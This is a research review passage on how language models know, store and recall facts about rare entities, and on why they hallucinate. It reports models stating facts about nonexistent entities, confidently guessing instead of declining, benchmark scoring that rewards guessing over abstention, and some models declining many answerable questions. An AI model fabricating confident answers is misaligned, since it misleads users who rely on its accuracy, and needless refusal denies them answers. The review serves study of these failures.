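### Newer models and longer answers

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, asked models for whole descriptions instead of single facts. Their dataset, RiDiC, has 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, again grouped into three tiers, this time by page views. A small Llama model split each English description into facts, 25 to 35 on average, and checked them against the entity's Wikipedia page. The scores below are the share of facts the page supported, first for popular entities and then for rare ones.

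| Model | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.74, 0.50 | 0.88, 0.63 | 0.77, 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.58, 0.25 | 0.72, 0.43 | 0.53, 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61, 0.27 | 0.74, 0.42 | 0.58, 0.35 |

The two small models scored about twice as high on popular entities as on rare ones. GPT-5 scored higher everywhere and its scores fell less on rare entities, but up to half of its statements about them still lacked support.

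A true statement counts as "unsupported" if the entity's Wikipedia page leaves it out, which is more likely for obscure rivers because their pages tend to be short. When Braslavski and colleagues added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, GPT-5's gap between popular and rare rivers shrank from 0.24 to 0.13, and the gaps for disasters and cars also shrank by almost half. But the gaps shrank mainly because the scores for popular entities fell, which suggests that the extra pages led the checker to make mistakes.

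River lengths are a cleaner test because the answers can be compared directly with Wikidata's figures. Llama's average error rose from 7% for popular rivers to 63% for rare ones, and Qwen's rose from 3% to 80%. GPT-5's rose only from 10% to 17%. Some of Wikidata's figures are wrong, however. It lists the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, for example, while Wikipedia gives 156, and one such mistake can raise an average considerably.

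Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, let the model choose what to say. Their prompt asks for every fact the model knows about an entity, as a list of triples. They then compare the list with reference texts from Wikipedia and other websites:

precision = supported statements in the list / all statements in the list

recall = reference facts that the list covers / all reference facts

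A June 2026 study tested three models on 600 entities and measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements. The rare group had fewer than 20 statements per entity, the middle group 20 to 49, and the popular group 50 or more. GPT-5.4's precision hardly varied, at 0.757 for the rare group, 0.745 for the middle group and 0.792 for the popular group. With 1,000 statements checked per group, differences this small could be due to chance. But its recall rose from 0.242 for the rare group to 0.285 for the middle group and 0.387 for the popular group. GPT-5.4 therefore listed a smaller share of the facts about rare entities, but the facts it did list were about as reliable as those it listed for popular ones.

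For DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, precision fell from 0.630 for popular entities to 0.512 for rare ones, and recall fell from 0.362 to 0.264. Llama 4 Scout's recall was below 0.09 in every popularity group, so it could not differ much between groups.

Different instructions probably explain much of why GPT-5 made so many more unsupported statements about rare entities when GPT-5.4 did not. Giordano and Razniewski told the model in their prompt that five or ten facts may be enough for a less popular subject and that it should return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. In RiDiC, GPT-5's descriptions contained nearly as many facts for rare rivers as for popular ones (27 on average, compared with 30), and a model that has stored only ten facts about a river has to make up the rest.

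A few-shot prompt is even more restrictive because it requires one particular fact. A model can't replace Palau's capital with an easier fact, such as the ocean Palau is in. So recall is a better guide than precision to how a model would do on a list of pairs.

Recall also depends on how readily a model answers. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, though its parameters had not changed. It returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, which the researchers suspect results from safety training. Part of the model's lower recall on rare entities may also come from caution.

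The models listed facts about entities that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". Given 100 such entities, GPT-5.4 did this for 22, DeepSeek for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

### What these measures miss

The rare entities in these tests are often not very rare. Wikidata has 426,449 rivers, of which 40,914 have an English Wikipedia page. For RiDiC, Braslavski and colleagues kept only rivers with such a page and excluded very short articles because they needed enough text to check the answers, which left 17,783. Even the "rare" rivers in RiDiC are therefore among the best-documented 4%. Giordano and Razniewski likewise require an article of at least 2,000 characters and ten Wikidata statements. Accuracy on a typical entry in a large database is probably lower than either study suggests.

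An overall score also depends on how many questions come from each tier. On Head-to-Tail's film questions, GPT-4 scored 59.3% for the popular tier, 55.0% for the middle tier and 10.9% for the rare tier. Weighting the tiers equally gives an average of about 42%. But more than 98% of the people and 99.9% of the titles in the film database are in the rare tier, so GPT-4's accuracy across the whole database would be close to 11%.

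One way to test a model on subjects outside Wikipedia is to let it choose them. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles. Of 1,000 articles sampled at random, 433 were about subjects without a Wikipedia page. The researchers found usable evidence on the web for 311 of these, and judged 57.6% of the statements true, 0.6% false and 41.8% impossible to verify. This shows that models store facts that can't be measured with benchmarks based on Wikipedia. But GPT-5-mini picked both the subjects and the facts, so these figures don't measure its accuracy on obscure subjects picked by someone else.

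Page views also depend on the language. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between English and Chinese page views for rivers and cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. A flood that few English speakers read about may be well known in China. GPT-5 scored 0.38 to 0.42 overall in Chinese, compared with 0.55 to 0.67 in English. Automatic scoring accounts for some of this gap. When the researchers translated human-rated facts into Chinese, the automatic score was about 8 points below the human one.

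Rare entities are also more likely to share a name. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and 3,293 of the river names that Braslavski and colleagues collected are not unique. In a bare list of pairs, the model can't tell from the name alone which river is meant. If it gives the length of the famous one, the answer may count as wrong even if the model has stored both lengths correctly.

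Rarity can also depend on subject area, culture or time. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that researchers have no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. This makes it hard to compare the fall in accuracy from "popular" to "rare" entities across studies.

### Which early findings still hold

Models are still less accurate on rare entities, as they were in 2022, but the best models now know much more about them. Based on calculations from the results in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro knew about 84% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 60% of those from the least-viewed fifth, even without reasoning before it answered. GPT-3 scored 19% on unpopular subjects in PopQA. The two tests use different questions, but the newer one is stricter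 in one way, because a fact counts as known only if the model correctly answers four versions of the question.

Mallen and colleagues' prediction that practical models would learn little about rare entities no longer holds for subjects with a Wikipedia page. But progress has been uneven. Giordano and Razniewski tested nine OpenAI models with a score that combines precision and recall. The score rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5 scored only 0.165, mainly because its recall was low.

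*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on facts from web pages that quality filters would normally remove from training data, using cases where two sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26, 1910, and another as August 27. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, an open model, failed on only 2 to 3% of the questions, while the smallest Qwen3.5 model failed on 81%. The low failure rates don't show that the problem with rare entities has almost gone, because a model can avoid a failure by giving either account, and Mother Teresa, for one, is well known. The three leading models gave both accounts only about half the time. The less common account is arguably the rarer fact, so this result is better evidence about the long tail than the low failure rates are.

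Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size, and this has also held over a much wider range of sizes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variance. Newer models were not measurably better than older ones of the same size, which suggests that progress on rare facts since 2022 has come mostly from larger models.

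The estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters is harder to assess, because outsiders can't count the relevant documents in the largest models' training data. Li's hardest questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one verifiable detail, such as a paper, a system or a co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both for researchers with 10 to 50 citations, which suggests that models are still far from reliable on rare entities.

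## Are rare facts missing from the model, or stored but hard to reach?

When a model gives a wrong answer about a rare entity, the fact may be missing from its parameters, or it may be stored in a form the prompt doesn't retrieve. The wrong answer looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. A missing fact calls for a larger model or more training text, whereas retrieving a stored fact may take only a different question or some reasoning before the answer. There is good evidence for both explanations, but it comes mostly from tests on different sets of facts.

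### How much a parameter can hold

The number of parameters in a model limits how much it can store. To measure this limit, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a name and six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, nearly all drawn at random so that no model could guess them.

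The unit of storage is the bit. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, and everything about a person except the name takes 47.6. If a model with P parameters has learned N people perfectly, the number of bits it stores per parameter is

R = N × [log₂(N₀ / N) + 47.6] / P

Here N₀ is 160 million, the number of possible names, and log₂(N₀ / N) is the number of bits per person needed to learn which of those names are in use. For 10 million people this is 4 bits each, which brings the total for names and biographies together to 516 million bits. If the model has not fully learned the biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li subtract the bits it still lacks.

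Their best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3, whatever their depth or width. So a model needs around 260 million parameters to store the facts about those 10 million people. Models without any feed-forward layers also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, which is further evidence that attention layers can store facts.

Each fact had to appear 1,000 times in training, in any wording, for models to store 2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

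Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model that predicts these strings better than chance must have memorized something about them. Each string contains 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits, and the amount memorized is the total for all strings minus the bits needed to encode them using the model's predictions. As the number of strings grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

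Morris and colleagues' figure is probably higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's partly because the two teams counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentence patterns, which their figure of 2 bits per parameter doesn't count, while random strings have no patterns to learn. Repetition mattered in both experiments. When Morris and colleagues used 8 million strings, each string came up only about 256 times, and one model had stored little more than half of its usual maximum by the end of training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers trained on random labels, so the number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up.

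### How many founding years fit in a billion parameters?

Li estimates that a founding year costs about 9 bits. The year an institution was founded usually lies between 1500 and 2025, which leaves roughly 500 options, and log₂ 500 is close to 9. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters could hold

2 × 10⁹ / 9 ≈ 222 million founding years.

That is about 30 times the number of articles in English Wikipedia. Real models of this size fall far short of it. Models with fewer than a billion parameters answer almost no questions in the third of Li's seven tiers of obscurity.

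One reason is that rare facts don't get 1,000 exposures, and another is that they appear among a lot of other text. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on data with seven tokens of junk for every useful one. After 100 exposures, the capacity for useful facts was 20 times lower than without the junk. The table applies their results to the founding years.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Founding years |
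|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, useful text only | 2 | 222 million |
| 100 exposures, useful text only | 1 | 111 million |
| 100 exposures, seven parts junk to one part useful text | 0.05 | 5.6 million |

Even the estimate in the last row is too high for rare facts, since a fact stated in one Wikipedia sentence came up only three or four times in GPT-3's training. The calculation also ignores the space needed for the institutions' names and assumes every parameter stores founding years, although the model needs room for grammar, reasoning and other facts. The 20-fold loss may be too pessimistic, though, because ordinary web text isn't pure junk.

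The junk interfered much less with storing frequent facts. With 1,000 exposures, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Mixing junk into the training text therefore widens the gap between common and rare facts. Putting a label such as a website's name before the useful passages cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold, apparently because the models learned which sources were worth storing.

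### How a fact gets in

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* that a model learns a fact little by little. Each exposure somewhat raises the probability the model gives the fact, and the gain then fades, following a power law in the number of training steps. Models forget more slowly when trained with larger batches (more text per training step) and faster when trained on duplicated text. Chang and colleagues offer this pattern of gain and forgetting as an explanation for models' poor results on rare facts.

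A simplified example shows how it could work. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 1% and a common wrong answer with 20%. To draw level, the right answer has to gain log 20 ≈ 3.0 in log-odds. Suppose also that each exposure adds 0.5 and that a share r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. Over many exposures the gain approaches

0.5 / (1 − r)

For a frequent fact with r = 0.9, the limit is 5.0, and the right answer is easily the most likely. For a rare fact with r = 0.2, the limit is 0.6, which only improves the odds from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 11. The numbers are invented, and a power law doesn't remove a fixed share each time. But the example shows that a fact can leave a trace in the parameters without ever becoming the model's answer. Such a fact is only partly stored, and a prompt that weakens the wrong answer might still lead the model to give the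 right one.

Badhe and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of gradients, which determine how training adjusts the model's parameters. The expected adjustment for a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, so rare facts produce few adjustments, and later adjustments from common text can overwrite those few.

Even when an entity is famous, some facts about it appear much less often in text than its name does. A famous bridge comes up in thousands of texts, for example, but few of them mention when it opened. In Li's study, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time for entities with pages in at most five Wikipedia language editions. For entities with pages in 16 or more, they gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47% of the time.

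### Questions that only larger models can answer

If storage capacity limits how many rare facts a model knows, larger models should answer more of the obscure questions, and better training methods shouldn't make much difference at a given size. Li's benchmark, Incompressible Knowledge Probes, tests this with 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out from other facts. About 560 come from Wikidata, and 345 ask about computer scientists. GPT-5 wrote most of the rest, mainly the easy questions.

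Six landmark models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the seven tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark model answers it correctly and the second does not. The last tier contains the questions that none of the six answers correctly.

Across the 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points of accuracy. At a fixed size, accuracy rose with later release dates by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2. Newer training methods have evidently made small models better at reasoning without giving them more facts. Among models that use only some of their parameters for each token, total size predicted accuracy better than the number in use, as expected if facts are spread over all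 the parameters.

The design partly accounts for the straight line between accuracy and the logarithm of model size. Each open landmark model is 4 to 15 times larger than the one before, so a model larger by that factor will tend to master about one more tier. But the design does not force models from 19 developers onto the same line or prevent newer ones from rising above it.

Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy. These estimates are rough, with a 90% prediction interval that extends about threefold in each direction. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code for the paper's first version set negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This raised the scores of small models, which make many wrong guesses. They also judged 131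 questions to be ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, many of whom share their names with others.

Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper in about four days, without any review, and that no single estimate would be honest. The revised version removes the penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 questions and estimates GPT-5.5 at 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The estimates for closed models are therefore close to useless here, but the finding that release date has no effect held up in every test in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*.

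A bigger problem with using the benchmark as evidence that facts are missing is that it only records whether a model answers correctly. A model fails a question if it can't recall a stored fact or declines to give it. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. It seems unlikely that the newer model had lost that many facts.

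### Stored in one form, asked for in another

Models can store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies that always appeared in the same wording. The models memorized them word for word but could answer almost no questions about them. Varying the wording solved the problem. Rare facts are the most likely to appear in only one wording, so one would expect the same problem with them in ordinary training.

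Calderon and colleagues looked for such facts in 13 real models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

In the test of whether a model had encoded a fact, it received the original passage, about 100 words long, cut off just before the answer. It then either continued the passage or answered a question about the missing part. In the test of whether it knew the fact, it answered four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, in different wordings, and two ask for the band. Each model answered every question eight times and passed if more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

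A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two tests with the passage, and as known only if it passes all four tests without the passage. The table shows the results in percent. "Thinking" means the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, never recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
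| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The small remainder consists of facts that a model gave only with thinking and had not encoded, so it may have inferred them.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% and 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 34% and 26% of them, so most of their errors involve facts they had stored. In the smallest Gemma model, nearly all errors come from missing facts. As the Gemma models get larger, the share of missing facts falls steeply, but the share of facts that are encoded but never recalled rises from 13% to about 32%.

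Popularity mattered much more for recall than for encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3%. Multiplying the two steps gives the overall shares from the previous section:

popular: 0.995 × 0.846 = 84%

rare: 0.945 × 0.633 = 60%

If Gemini 3 Pro had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the 60% would rise only to 63%. If it had recalled them as reliably as the popular ones, the figure would rise to 80%. By these figures, recall accounts for most of the gap.

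### The reversal curse

Two of the four questions reverse the direction of the original passage, and models answer these correctly less often. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B. For example, it may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

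Training is a likely explanation. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a sentence that mentions the band first teaches it to get from the band to the club, but not the reverse. A well-known fact appears often enough in both orders, but a rare one may appear in only one.

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74.0%. When they turned the same questions into multiple choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the forward ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. So the link seems to exist in both directions, at least strongly enough for the model to recognize the right answer among four. But recognition is a much weaker test, because the model can pick the right answer by ruling out the other three.

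The order of the items in each pair therefore matters in a few-shot list. If a model was trained mostly on sentences like "Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau", a list that puts the capital before the country matches the training text, while a list that puts the country first requires the model to recall the fact in reverse.

### What thinking recovers

Thinking doesn't change a model's parameters, so if it produces a correct answer that the model couldn't give directly, the model must have stored either that answer or something from which to infer it. In WikiProfile, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models trained to think had encoded but could not give directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Each fact links a subject to an answer in a single step, which leaves little to deduce, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what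 it has stored.

Another check was whether thinking helps only by producing more varied guesses. If so, it would make the model more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts, but not consistently correct. Models trained to think became more consistently correct. The Gemma models, which were only told to reason step by step, mostly fit the guessing explanation, as they were right at least once more often but right in all eight attempts less often.

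Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for the least-viewed pages and 11 points for the most-viewed ones. It also cut GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brings out simple facts that are otherwise practically unreachable. One reason is that the model first writes down related facts, which then prompt the answer. If the model makes up one of these related facts, the final answer is more likely to be false. This matters for rare entities because a model with little stored about an entity has fewer true facts to start from.

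*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and found that their default reasoning was not their best for recalling facts. They could learn to do better through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, which is hard to explain unless some of the facts were already stored in the models.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

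WikiProfile makes it easy for a fact to count as encoded and hard for it to count as known. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any test, with or without the passage, and that the tests were independent. It would pass at least one of two encoding tests for

1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts

and all four knowledge tests for

0.9⁴ = 66%.

These figures are not far from Gemini 3 Pro's 98% and 72%, even though recall is no harder than encoding for this imaginary model. The definitions clearly create some gap, but a smaller one than in this example, because real tests of the same fact are not independent.

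GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it had encoded, which leaves 35% unrecalled. On the forward questions alone, 17% were unrecalled, so the reverse questions account for about half of the unrecalled facts. If only the forward questions counted, GPT-5 would recall about 79% of all the facts tested, instead of 62%.

The gap between rare and popular facts also depends on the definitions. GPT-5's successes in the two directions were almost independent. Full independence would make it succeed in both 61% of the time (0.829 × 0.740), close to the actual 65%. If the same holds for Gemini 3 Pro, and it always gets both wordings right or both wrong, its recall in one direction would be √0.846 = 92% for popular facts and √0.633 = 80% for rare ones, a gap of 12 points instead of 21.

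The encoding measure, by contrast, understates the gap between popular and rare facts, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests. If the tests were independent, Gemini 3 Pro's scores of 99.5% for popular facts and 94.5% for rare ones would correspond to 93% and 77% on a single test. But both tests use the same passage, so they can't be fully independent, and the gap on a single test is probably between 5 and 16 points. After these adjustments, it's no longer obvious that rare facts in WikiProfile are mainly a recall problem.

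The passage might also help a model to guess. Once the model has read that a band comes from Glasgow and who the other members were, fewer bassists are plausible. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess, and the smallest Gemma model completed only 14% with the same passages, so guessing can't explain most of the successes, but a large model may guess better. Their decision to require only more than half the answers to be correct matters less. Even when they required nearly perfect scores, the leading models had encoded almost all the facts, and thinking was still necessary for more than 10%.

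The definitions can't explain the effect of thinking, because the comparison uses the same four questions and the same standard. GPT-5 could recall 21.5% of the facts only with thinking. Some of that gain may come from answering the harder direction more reliably, but that also depends on reaching stored facts.

### Different kinds of rare

Li's results and those of Calderon and colleagues seem to conflict most on how much thinking helps. In WikiProfile, thinking raised the share of facts GPT-5 knew from 62% to 84%. On Li's questions, it raised GPT-5's score only from 75.8% to 76.5%. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, the average gain was 2.3 points. The gain was largest for questions of medium difficulty and disappeared in the rarest tier.

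Part of the difference is due to scoring. Li asked each question once and in one direction, so there were fewer failures that thinking could fix. But the main reason is probably the choice of entities. Every fact in WikiProfile comes from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, and developers nearly always include Wikipedia in their training text, often more than once. Calderon and colleagues also dropped facts if a web search turned up more than one answer or left the question unclear. Their "rare" facts are therefore rare only compared with others on Wikipedia.

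Li's hardest questions cover even rarer facts, about little-cited computer scientists and the founding years of obscure places. The best models answered only 22 to 28% of the rarest tier correctly, and some of those answers were lucky guesses. If thinking recovers stored facts, its failure to help on this tier suggests that most of those facts are missing from the models. Thinking helped most on questions of medium difficulty, so models seem to have stored more of those facts than they can readily produce.

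Whether a rare fact is missing or stored but hard to reach depends on the model. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model lacks most of the facts in Wikipedia's opening paragraphs, while Gemini 3 Pro has nearly all of them. As models grow, facts that were missing become stored but hard to reach, and those still missing concern increasingly obscure entities. Li estimates that storing a fact takes no fewer parameters than it did in 2023, whereas recall can improve without extra parameters.

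A bare few-shot list makes recall about as hard as it can be, because it includes no passage about the new subject, gives the model no room to think before answering, and fixes the direction of the question. If a large model completes "Palau" with "Koror", the former capital, it has probably still stored the right answer, "Ngerulmud", since every encyclopedia lists the capitals of countries. The model may well produce that answer if it can think first, or if it is given the opening of an article about Palau that stops before naming the capital. For a village with no Wikipedia page, the same steps would more likely produce a different guess.

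## Can the model tell when it is guessing, and will it say so?

A made-up answer about a village does less harm if the model marks it as a guess. Users began testing whether a model could mark its guesses soon after GPT-3 came out. The results depended a lot on whether the prompt allowed the model to decline to answer.

### Nonsense questions and "yo be real"

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker reports giving GPT-3 a standard prompt with five solved questions, then asking it questions that have no sensible answer. GPT-3 answered them as if they were ordinary questions. It answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that the president of the United States was William Penn in 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I in 1600. The answers about presidents are the same kind of guess as "Koror". Lacker called them good guesses in a sense,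 because Penn and Elizabeth had each been in charge of some territory connected with the later United States.

All five examples in Lacker's prompt had answers, so nothing in it suggested that the model could decline to answer. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added an instruction to reply "yo be real" to nonsense, along with two examples, and GPT-3 then gave that reply to the question about bonks. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020) tried a longer version of this prompt on 51 questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it got wrong were unanswerable, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

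GPT-3's answers also depended on accidental features of the examples in the prompt. It at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both examples that began with "how" were nonsense. It answered correctly after two sensible "how" questions were added to the prompt.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He was responding to a LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, that used a similar prompt. Davis added "I don't know" as a third kind of reply and gave one example of each kind. GPT-3 then output "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. When it did answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged it better than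 chance but "certainly not reliable".

He also ran some of the questions with the original prompt, which did not offer "I don't know". GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know". So in this very small test, the extra option replaced false answers rather than correct ones. GPT-3 had some usable information about which questions it would get wrong, but the prompt had to offer "I don't know" as an answer for this to show.

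### Why the training text leads to guesses

Text that mentions someone's birthday nearly always gives the date, because writers who don't know the date usually don't bring up the birthday. A model that predicts such text well will therefore produce a date even for a person it has never read about. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turned this idea into a lower bound on how often a model states falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know".

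The argument relies on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives statements a 30% probability, about 30% of them are true. Training a model to predict text favors calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could predict better by rescaling them.

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 100 well-known people, with eight statements each, and the other 200 are about 200 people who come up once each. The share of statements about people who come up exactly once is the singleton rate:

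sr = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share also estimates the chance that the next birthday statement will be about someone new. If users ask about people as often as such texts mention them, about 20% of their questions will be about someone the model has never read about. A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that always answers will be wrong on at least

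0.20 × 364/365 = 19.9% of the questions.

The model may well have memorized the birthdays of the 200 people it read about once. These people matter only because their number helps estimate how many other people are missing from the text.

The exact bound allows for chance and for imperfect calibration. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers per question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, this gives

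0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 18%.

With only 1,000 examples, the third term alone is greater than 1, so the bound gives no information.

Kalai and colleagues prove the bound by comparing writing statements with the simpler task of labeling them as valid or false. A model can label a statement by checking whether it gives the statement more than a certain probability. They show that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in labeling an equal mix of valid and false statements. If a person never appears in the training data, the model can't distinguish the true birthday from the false ones, so it rejects them all and mislabels the true half of the mix. Twice that error rate of one half is one, so nearly every birthday the model writes for such people will be false.

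A model can avoid the bound by saying "I don't know" about everyone it has never read about. In the example, it would give that reply to 20% of the questions, although the training text always gives a date, so δ would be 0.2 and cancel the singleton rate. The bound therefore applies only to models that stay close to the statistics of their training text. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had no further training. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

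### How far the bound applies

The proof assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else in the training text hints at the answer. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of native languages, which a model can often guess from a person's name. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that questions are as frequent as they are in that text. Someone filling in a database asks about each person once, however obscure, and far more than 20% of their questions could be about people the model has never read about. For a list of rare entities, the error rate may therefore be much higher than the bound.

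The bound also doesn't explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly in training. Nearly every capital appears many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero, but a model may still answer "Koror". Similarly, Kalai and Vempala expect most references to books and articles to appear more than once, since people publish to be read, but models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. The storage and recall problems in the previous section can cause errors even when the singleton rate is zero.

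*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in experiments and found that it held in general. However, the size of each effect varied so much with the model and the data that the study draws only qualitative conclusions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes trivially true once the training text is large compared with the number of unseen statements. To avoid this, Kalai and Vempala had to make a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

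### Why later training leaves guesses in place

The further training that turns a base model into a useful assistant could teach it to decline when it doesn't know an answer, but it can also teach it to guess. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of questions with correct answers, some of them about people the model has never read about. To fit those examples, the model has to give specific answers it has no basis for, and it may then do the same for other unfamiliar people.

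According to Kalai and colleagues, a 2024 study by Gekhman and others found that fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. The model probably learns the form of the answers and how to use the facts it has stored before it memorizes the new ones. A developer could stop fine-tuning early, or pair unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" in the training data. But the developer must first find out which facts the model lacks, because a large model may have stored facts that a small one lacks.

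Kalai and colleagues mainly blame how developers score their models. On most tests, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a guess can only help. A model that guesses on 3,650 questions about birthdays it doesn't know will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and will rank above a model that declines to answer them all. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

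OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns of the table are percentages, and the last shows what each model would have scored if every wrong answer had lost it a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 |

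On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. If the two models stored about the same facts, o4-mini's extra answers added only two correct ones per 100 questions, along with 49 more wrong ones.

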